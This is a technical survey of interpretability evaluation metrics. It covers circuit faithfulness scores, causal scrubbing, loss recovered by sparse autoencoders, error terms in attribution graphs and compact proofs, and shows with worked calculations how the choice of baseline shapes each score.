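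We can check this interpretation. If the activations hold only C, an intervention fails when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. This happens 3/16 of the time, so the expected IIA is 81%, close to the observed value. An intervention that changed nothing would score 53%. We calculated both percentages ourselves. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and found A as a further step.

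When a score is mediocre, sorting the inputs can thus point to a specific correction. But a bucket can also be trivially consistent. A single input always is, and so is any group in which the variable and the answer never change, if the intervention has no effect. Li and colleagues avoid very small buckets by tolerating a few failures, and they use the classifier to test whether the boundary holds for new inputs. Neither step rules out a large bucket in which nothing varies, so researchers should also report the score that an intervention with no effect would get in each bucket.

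## Circuit faithfulness scores and the baselines they depend on

An alignment map links a network to a whole algorithm. Many researchers start with the simpler question of which parts of the network produce a given behavior. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that they propose as the answer. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. A circuit can also specify edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

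To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with values that should tell the network nothing about the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the circuit's faithfulness as

(circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated).

The three terms measure the behavior with only the circuit intact, with everything ablated, and with the whole network intact. The measure is usually the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, where logits are the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. A faithfulness of 0% means the circuit does no better than a fully ablated network, and 100% means it matches the full network. The whole network always scores 100%, so the score means little without the circuit's size.

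### One circuit, three scores

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of inputs, and resampling with its value on another input. The choice of ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score.

Suppose a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The circuit produces a signal of +2 if Mary is the right answer and −2 if John is. A component outside the circuit multiplies this signal by a strength, which is 3 for this prompt, so the full model's logit difference in favor of Mary is 6. On a second prompt, where John is right, the strength is 1. The table replaces the first prompt's strength with the second's for resampling, and with the average of the two for mean ablation (own calculations).

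| Ablation | Strength after ablation | Circuit | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| Resampled | 1 | 2 | −2 | 50% |

Zero ablation gives the lowest score because it sets the strength to 0, although the strength is at least 1 on both prompts. The other two methods replace the strength with a more realistic value.

A circuit can also score more than 100% if it leaves out components that work against the behavior. If the circuit adds 7 to the logit difference and the rest of the network subtracts 2, the full difference is 5, so under zero ablation the circuit scores 7/5, or 140%. A score of exactly 100% doesn't show that a circuit is complete, because the circuit may leave out helpful and harmful components of equal strength.

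Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary scores. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full network. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 100%, which penalizes any mismatch with the full network's performance, so zero is best. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding components that work against the task, because including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness. The objection is fair for small circuits, but a full explanation of the network has to include those components.

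### The circuit for indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John, like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task that they had found by hand in GPT-2 small. They reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. It became the most studied circuit in any language model.

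Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of whole components with an average over prompts that mention three different names and so have no right answer. They had specified their circuit in terms of edges, but when Miller and colleagues replaced individual edges instead of whole components, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating every word position, not just those outside the circuit, lowered the score. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

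The faithfulness score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 10 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 8 and 1. The first method gives 89% and the second gives 540% (own calculation). On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores of tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

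These results show that the choice of ablation partly determines what a circuit has to explain, not that the circuit is wrong. Under zero ablation, a circuit for IOI must include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that behavior intact and tests only how the model chooses between the names. Miller and colleagues showed the difference in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the words. Resampling does not affect this edge, because the positions are the same in every input, but zero ablation removes that information. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

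The fully ablated network is a trivial baseline, and its performance also depends on the ablation method. In another task, a model has to name an athlete's sport from three options. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the level expected from guessing. Resampling from athletes in other sports reduced it to 0%, because it pushed the model toward a wrong answer. If the full model were always right, a circuit with 60% accuracy would have a faithfulness of 40% under mean ablation and 60% under resampling (own calculation). Wang and colleagues did not subtract any such baseline from their 87%.

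*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for the same task can also depend on the wording of the prompts. It used a fast automated method to find IOI circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on prompts with two people scored only 7% on such prompts and −62% on prompts with three. Because this circuit was poor even on two-person prompts, its failure on three-person prompts is weak evidence about better circuits.

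### Causal scrubbing and errors that cancel

A faithfulness score tests where a computation happens but not what each part computes. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. The researcher states a hypothesis about what information each part of the network holds. The method then replaces every activation with one from another input that should be equivalent under this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

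One hypothesis about the network that adds three digits, a, b and c, is that some neurons hold a + b, to which the network later adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), we may replace those neurons' activations with the ones from (3, 0, 9), because a + b is 3 in both cases. For the later step, we may use any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 5, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. If the neurons instead hold b + c and the network later adds a, the output is 9 + 7 = 16.

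The usual summary is the loss recovered:

(random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − full loss).

The random loss is the error when the right answers are shuffled among the inputs. For random digits and squared error, it is 49.5. The false hypothesis about b + c produces a scrubbed loss of 33, so it recovers a third of the loss (own calculation). A hypothesis can therefore get a modest score even if it is wrong about what a component does. A hypothesis can also easily score 100% without providing any insight. For example, the hypothesis that every part of the network needs all the information in its input permits no replacements, so the loss stays the same.

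Causal scrubbing compares the average loss before and after the replacements, which allows errors to cancel. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the rest, while the scrubbed model does the reverse. The average loss is identical, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the two models disagree on every prompt. If there are only two possible answers, the KL divergence between their outputs averages 0.63 bits (own calculation). KL divergence is never negative, so disagreements on different prompts cannot cancel.

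Researchers disagree about which measure to use. Defenders of the average point out that it is sometimes what they want to explain, for example why a model does well on a test set. A network also contains random interference that changes individual outputs but doesn't affect performance, and a KL score penalizes an explanation for leaving it out. This argument is reasonable for questions about average performance but much weaker when someone wants to rule out rare failures, which an average can hide. One compromise is to average the absolute change in loss on each prompt, which would be 0.85 bits in the example above (own calculation). Another is to look for the permitted replacement that does the most damage.

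### Random circuits

A circuit should at least do better than a random subset of the network. To measure this baseline, Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random importance score and built circuits from the highest-scoring edges. These circuits had CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75. On the benchmark's scale, a circuit that recovers nothing with half of the edges and everything with all of them scores 0.75 (own calculation), so random circuits seem to recover very little even when they contain half of the network. The best methods usually scored below 0.1. One method, which selects edges by the similarity of activations without testing their effects, did worse than random on the IOI task in two of the four models.

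*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compared six published circuits with random ones. Two of the six were synthetic, meaning programmers had built them into the network. The other four came from trained transformers, including the IOI circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The IOI and greater-than circuits were both significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

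Random circuits of the same size become easier to beat as circuits grow. Suppose a task requires every edge in a certain set, and a random circuit keeps each edge independently with 90% probability. It contains the whole set 35% of the time if the set has 10 edges, and 0.003% of the time if it has 100 (own calculation). A proposed circuit could therefore beat nearly all random ones and still contain many edges that do nothing.

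Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests:

- The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often on individual inputs.
- Without the circuit, the rest of the network should retain no information about how well the full model does.
- Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge added at random.

Only the two synthetic circuits passed all three tests. Of the circuits from trained models, the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Although these two had scored well against random circuits, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

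### How many circuits pass

Several circuits can pass the same faithfulness test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. With B ablated to zero, A still produces the right output, and vice versa. So A alone, B alone, and both together are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit does not single one out, because A and B are interchangeable. With ten copies instead of two, 1,023 circuits would be perfectly faithful, and ten of them would have one component (own calculation).

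A different intervention settles the question here. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but an explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. An explanation that mentions only A fails in the same way when we set B to 1, so only the circuit with both components passes both tests. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal the redundant pathways.

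*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation such as AND or OR to each neuron.

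No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons. The number of connections between neurons rose only from 10 to 40 (own calculation). The true increase in interpretations is probably larger, because the search excluded circuits that used most of the network.

These were toy networks, and training them on more tasks reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models perform many tasks, so they may have less spare capacity for redundant pathways. But Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The search could not cover the whole network, so the number of complete circuits is unknown.

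*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes random networks as a baseline, which could be another safeguard. Twenty of them are enough to test a circuit's score at the usual 5% significance level. But the paper's own experiments use probes, and faithfulness is harder to compare against random networks. A random network cannot do the task, so its full and ablated results are almost the same, and the faithfulness formula divides by the difference between them. A network with only some of its layers reset may be a better comparison for circuits.

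### Scores across model sizes

Researchers have compared some faithfulness scores across model sizes. The table gives CMD scores from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues for the IOI task and for simple multiple-choice questions about an object's color. GPT-2 has no score on the second task because it cannot answer the questions.

| Model | Parameters | Random circuits, IOI | Best method, IOI | Best method, multiple choice |
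|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.75 | 0.02 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The scores show no sign of getting worse with size on IOI, but they get slightly worse on the multiple-choice questions. Llama's best score on difficult science questions was 0.18. The four models also differ in design and training, so we cannot attribute these differences to size alone.

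CMD is also insensitive to the circuits that matter most in a large model. It is an area over all circuit sizes, so the range below 1% of the edges accounts for only a hundredth of the total. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% would score 0.014, which rounds to the best result for Llama. In that model, 1% is about 16,000 edges (own calculations). A method can therefore get an excellent CMD score even if every circuit small enough for a person to understand fails.

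*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because it uses five models from the same family, Pythia, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits' share of the model's edges fell from about 30% in the smallest model to about 3% in the largest. But larger models have many more edges, so the circuits grew from about 1,100 edges to more than 5,800 (own calculation, counting edges in the usual way).

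How the quality of these circuits changes with model size depends on the measure. In the smallest model, they kept 80–89% of the full model's accuracy, and in the largest they kept 83–94%. Over the same range, the KL divergence rose from about 0.25 to 0.51–0.65. The circuits in larger models may miss more of what the model does besides choosing the most likely word. Or the smallest model may be less sure of its answers, so ablation changes its predictions less. The KL divergence of a random or empty circuit at each size would help decide between these explanations.

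Comparing circuit sizes also requires a fixed level of faithfulness. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies GPT-2 small and models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, uses the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. The choice of threshold can change the result. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in an ordinary model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. The two circuits were the same size at 85%, but the ordinary model needed a much larger one closer to full faithfulness. No threshold has become standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standards as still evolving.

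A large model can also have several circuits with similar scores. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from smaller Llama 3 models to predict circuits for subtraction in larger ones. The predicted circuits did about as well as those found directly in the larger models, and often better. This could save a lot of computation, but similar scores do not show that the two methods found the same components.

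*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest recent results, on how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject. About 200 MLP neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each word position (own calculation), gave almost perfect faithfulness under mean ablation. A second test ablated only those 200 neurons, which removed almost all of the behavior. In the example with two copies, A alone would fail this second test because B would still produce the right output. However, the test sentences followed four simple templates, and the attention heads kept working normally. The 200 neurons therefore account well for what the MLP layers contribute to this task, but the rest of the mechanism may be much larger.

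## Sparse autoencoders: what a fixed percentage of recovered loss means in a larger model

The parts of a circuit are often hard to interpret because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Its encoder turns the activations for each token into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero number. Each entry in the list is a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's collection of autoencoders for its own language models, allows 50 or 100 active features per token, out of 32,000 to 128,000.

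The rebuilt activations never match the real ones exactly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents a similar collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, measures the error in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained is the autoencoder's average squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so predicting the average scores 100% and a perfect reconstruction scores 0%. The other measure is the rise in the language model's loss, its average surprisal at the next token in nats, when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. McDougall and colleagues caution that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

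### The baseline behind "98% recovered"

A rise in nats is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often convert it into a percentage of loss recovered, as in causal scrubbing. The unchanged model's loss counts as 100%, and the loss after setting all the layer's activations to zero usually counts as 0%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this zero baseline. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0 nats per token, 12 with the activations set to zero, and 2.2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Zeroing the activations adds 10 nats, and the autoencoder recovers 9.8 of them, or 98%.

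An ablated model is a very poor baseline. Guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so a model with a loss of 12 does worse than chance. Zeroing a layer erases everything the model has computed up to that point and gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. If the baseline were instead a simple language model with a loss of 4 nats, the same autoencoder would score 90% (own calculations).

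A rise of 0.2 nats per token is also larger than it sounds. At a loss of 2.0, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens, and at 2.2 among 9.0. The error is intensive (measured per token), so it adds up to 200 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens. The model with the reconstruction therefore gives a typical text of that length a probability about 10⁸⁷ times smaller than the original model does (own calculations).

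Many recent autoencoders score so close to 100% that the percentage hardly distinguishes them. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B recovered 99.7% of the loss, and another, trained on a hundredth of the data, recovered 99.5%. If ablation raises the loss by 10 nats, the first autoencoder raises it by 0.03 nats and the second by 0.05, or two thirds more (own calculation). Both had at least 1,700 active features per token, while the model's activations have 2,304 dimensions. An autoencoder with as many active features as dimensions could copy its input, so these scores are not far from a trivial baseline.

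Autoencoders with similar loss recovery can also differ in how useful their features are. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B autoencoders with loss recovery between 0.991 and 0.993. When a single feature had to identify a property of the text, the standard autoencoder scored 0.67 and two modified versions scored about 0.81.

### The same rise costs a better model more

Scaling laws offer a more meaningful unit. They describe how a language model's loss falls as developers spend more compute on training it. For illustration, suppose the loss after training with compute C is

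L(C) = 1.7 + k·C^(−0.15),

where k is a constant and 1.7 nats is the uncertainty in the text that no model could remove. Both 1.7 and the exponent are assumptions, roughly in line with published fits.

The loss of the model in the example is 0.3 nats above the floor, and the reconstruction raises this to 0.5. Under the assumed law, a model with the higher loss would need only (0.3/0.5)^(1/0.15), or 3.3%, of the original training compute. By this measure, using an autoencoder that recovers 98% of the loss is equivalent to cutting the model's training compute by about 97%. The table applies the same 0.2-nat rise to four models, all with an ablated loss of 12 (own calculations).

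| Model's loss | Training compute (first model = 1) | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of the model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 97.8% | 39% |
| 2.5 | 25 | 97.9% | 23% |
| 2.0 | 18,000 | 98.0% | 3.3% |
| 1.8 | 27 million | 98.0% | 0.07% |

The loss recovered improves slightly from the first model to the last, while the equivalent compute falls sharply. Each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the one before, so the last few tenths of a nat take most of the training compute. A scaling law without a floor also shows a decline, but a smaller one. If the loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), the rise in loss would leave a model at a loss of 3.0 with the equivalent of 28% of its compute, and a model at 2.0 with 15%.

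A fixed percentage therefore becomes a weaker guarantee as models improve. To preserve the equivalent of half the compute under the first law, an autoencoder must recover 98.4% of the loss for the model with a loss of 3.0 and 99.9% for the model with a loss of 1.8 (own calculations).

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this conversion for GPT-4. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from one layer. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. Measured against zero ablation, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with compute because even a very poor explanation can score well against an ablated model.

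GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would give different figures. The conversion is also hard for outsiders to repeat, because it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute.

### An error that more features do not remove

Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed autoencoders with more features in total to reach the same error. For these models, the error also fell more slowly as features were added.

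The error also seemed to level off above zero. The formula that best fitted the GPT-4 autoencoders has one term that shrinks as the number of features n grows and another that depends only on the number of active features k:

unexplained variance = A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

With 128 active features, the fitted formula gives 28% unexplained variance for a million features, 23% for 16 million and 19% for 16 billion. The floor, B(k), is about 18%, and allowing 512 active features lowers it only to about 16% (own calculations from the published coefficients). Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, which is hard to build from a few features. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues established the law at a single layer.

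The floor applies to realistic autoencoders and cannot be a strict mathematical limit. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder could have a separate feature for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature. Such an autoencoder would be a lookup table with no explanatory content.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the remaining error consists of by training a linear map to predict it from the original activations. If the error comes only from missing features, and each feature is a direction in the activations, a linear map should be able to predict much of it. The part that the map cannot predict, the nonlinear error, is more likely to be something other than missing features of this kind.

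In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12% of the variance as autoencoders grew from 16,000 to a million features. The total error fell from about 31% to 22% over the same range, and the fitted curve levels off at 18.6% (own calculations from the published fit). The other 6 percentage points of that 18.6% are linearly predictable, but the fit implies that adding features would not remove them. These limits depend on the trend continuing for much larger autoencoders.

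Autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it poorly and found less interpretable features. But for its size, the nonlinear error still raised the model's loss about as much as the linear error did. The larger autoencoders also made most of their errors on the same tokens as the smaller ones. A researcher who cannot explain a passage with one autoencoder therefore has limited reason to expect a larger one to help.

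### When one direction holds almost all the variance

Unexplained variance also has a baseline problem. Many language models produce a few enormous activations, often at the first token and largely regardless of the text, so most of the variance can lie along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

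If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the relative error on the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the reported relative error. For Qwen-2.5-7B this factor is about 890. Reconstructing only the dominant direction and replacing everything else with its average would already explain about 99.89% of the variance (own calculation). A score of 99.96% should therefore be compared with 99.89% rather than with zero.

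The distortion does not always grow with the size of the model. The dominant direction holds 97% of the variance in GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, but only 70% in Gemma-2-9B. Delisle and Tan remove this direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error in the rest of the activations by a third, but about 22% of the variance outside the dominant direction is still unexplained (own calculation). *Qwen-Scope* deals with the same problem by leaving extremely large activations out of the training data.

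### Error terms in attribution graphs

Replacing one layer's activations tests only the features at that layer. To trace a whole computation, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all of a model's MLP layers at once in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP layers' outputs instead of reconstructing their activations. They trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

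The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. When it replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or very easily. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, even though it had more active features per token. This suggests that larger models are harder to reconstruct, but the two transcoders also differed in their training data.

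To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the real output and the reconstruction. They then draw an attribution graph showing how the tokens, features and error terms influence one another and the answer. The error terms make the replacement match the original model exactly on that prompt, whatever the transcoder does. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match, because the error terms would contain the entire computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the match holds only for the given input.

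Two scores therefore measure how much of the graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight on the nodes that most influence the answer. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error term. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

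Path length probably explains most of this gap. If a share c of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, the share that avoids error terms over a path of m steps is c^m. In another example from *Circuit Tracing*, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary transcoders. Combined with the completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78, these lengths give predicted replacement scores of 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual values. For a computation with ten steps, a completeness of 0.80 would give a replacement score of about 0.11 (own calculations).

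Researchers have since reported higher scores for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and for a Llama model with a billion parameters. But a high replacement score can be trivial to get. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), using all of the model's own neurons scores 1.0 because it leaves no error. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the number of active features. With 10 to 100 active features, one type of transcoder in that study did better than keeping the same number of neurons, and another type did not.

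Error terms can also hide a change in the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a language model but kept the transcoder trained on the unedited version. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06 because the error terms had absorbed the new computation. Both scores barely moved on prompts about other facts, so the change would barely have shown up in an average over many topics.

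Unusual prompts, which are often the ones that most interest safety researchers, cause similar trouble. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

### Explaining one behavior at a time

An autoencoder with a large total error can still be useful. The total covers everything the model has learned, most of which is unrelated to any particular behavior. Researchers who claim that one feature causes one behavior can test the claim by changing that feature in the original model, whatever the autoencoder has missed elsewhere.

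When Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, the attribution graph contains separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The graph predicts this kind of error, in which only the last digit is wrong. In the small model's graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. The graphs are therefore informative about individual mechanisms, though far from exact.

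*Qwen-Scope* makes a similar case with practical uses in models of up to 35 billion parameters. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen team found a highly active feature for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. A rise in loss on unrelated texts would not undermine this result.

This defense works for claims that a feature is present and has some effect, but not for claims that something is absent, such as that a model has no hidden goal or did not use some piece of information. The supposedly absent mechanism could be in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much autoencoders miss and how much this matters in practice.

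We can't settle such questions from the loss recovered either. Suppose an autoencoder misses a feature that matters for only one token in a million, and missing it raises the loss on that token by 10 nats. The average loss then rises by 0.00001 nats. If ablation raises the average loss by 10 nats, the loss recovered falls by only 0.0001 percentage points (own calculation).

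## Proofs about small transformers: how errors add up through the layers

Most of the scores described so far are averages over a sample of inputs, so they can miss rare inputs on which an explanation fails. A proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least b. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close b is to the true accuracy.

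Proofs about a network's accuracy range between two trivial extremes. One shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work and excludes nothing. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding and takes far too long for any realistic network. A good explanation of the network lets a proof skip most of the inputs and still reach a useful bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that such a proof tests the explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

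Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound low but not false. Where the explanation does not cover part of the network, the program gives the unexplained activations the values that would lower accuracy the most, instead of zero or an average. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

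### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the input contains 40 and 35, the 40 gets about 480 times as much attention as the 35 (own calculation). The order of the numbers in the input hardly matters.

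Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies from this explanation, including brute force, which checks all 16.8 million inputs. The intermediate "cubic" proof uses the way attention mixes what the head copies from each number. If the network is right for each part of a mixture, it is also right for the mixture. For the input (3, 17, 40, 12), the proof only has to check sequences made from 40 (the largest number), 12 (the last number) and at most one of the other two. The remaining 100 strategies avoid checking even these combinations of three numbers by bounding parts of the network separately.

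| Proof | Average accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Subcubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Most compact | 28.3% | 2 million |

The last two proofs require about the same amount of computation here, but the most compact one avoids some calculations that would become lengthy in a larger network. The advantage over brute force also grows with input length. With ten numbers instead of four, brute force would have to check about 10¹⁸ sequences, while the cubic proof would need only about six times as much computation as before (own calculation).

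Even 28% is informative, because a network that always answered 63 would be right only 6% of the time. Some other compact strategies came close to the trivial proof, guaranteeing an accuracy of about 0.0003%, or 57 of the 16.8 million inputs (own calculations).

The bounds fall partly because taking the worst case for each part of the network separately ignores how the parts cancel. Suppose one part adds between 0 and 10 to the score of a wrong answer, depending on the largest number, and another part always subtracts the same amount, so the total effect is zero. A proof that bounds each part separately must allow for an increase of 10 from the first and no reduction from the second. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. Without this step, the subcubic proof guaranteed only 35% accuracy.

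### Small errors, added as if they agreed

Errors without a recognizable pattern were the hardest to handle. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying four matrices, and nearly all of the result follows one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. Before the usual rescaling, the score rises by about 7 from each number to the next (own calculation). After Gross and colleagues subtracted this pattern and some smaller ones, the rest of the four matrices looked like random noise.

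In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two scores by at most about 1.85, which is roughly a quarter of a step, so it hardly matters. But calculating this bound requires multiplying the matrices, the lengthy computation that a compact proof is supposed to avoid. The table compares bounds on the same error that are faster to compute. A matrix's "largest stretch" is the most it can lengthen any vector, and its "overall size" is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last column is this report's own calculation.

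| Method | Bound on the error | Steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Largest differences within rows, after multiplying some of the matrices | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Largest stretch of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Largest differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

The last bound is vacuous because the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440. The bound of 97 still guarantees that the largest number gets the highest score if it exceeds the others by at least 15, as it does in 36% of inputs (own calculations). A strategy that uses this bound guarantees 29% accuracy for the same network.

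If we bound each matrix separately, we have to assume that each one stretches the error as much as possible. That would happen only if the direction each matrix stretches most lined up with the direction the next one stretches most. In the real network, these directions do not line up. Gross and colleagues could confirm this by multiplying the matrices, but they found no shorter argument. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

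### From one layer to ninety-six

In a deep network, each layer also receives the errors of the layers before it. Suppose we can prove only that each layer multiplies an error by at most 1.5. After 12 layers, the depth of GPT-2 small, the bound has grown by a factor of about 130. After 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, the factor is about 8 × 10¹⁶. To guarantee a final error below 1, the first error would have to be smaller than about 10⁻¹⁷, which is less than the rounding error of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic (own calculations).

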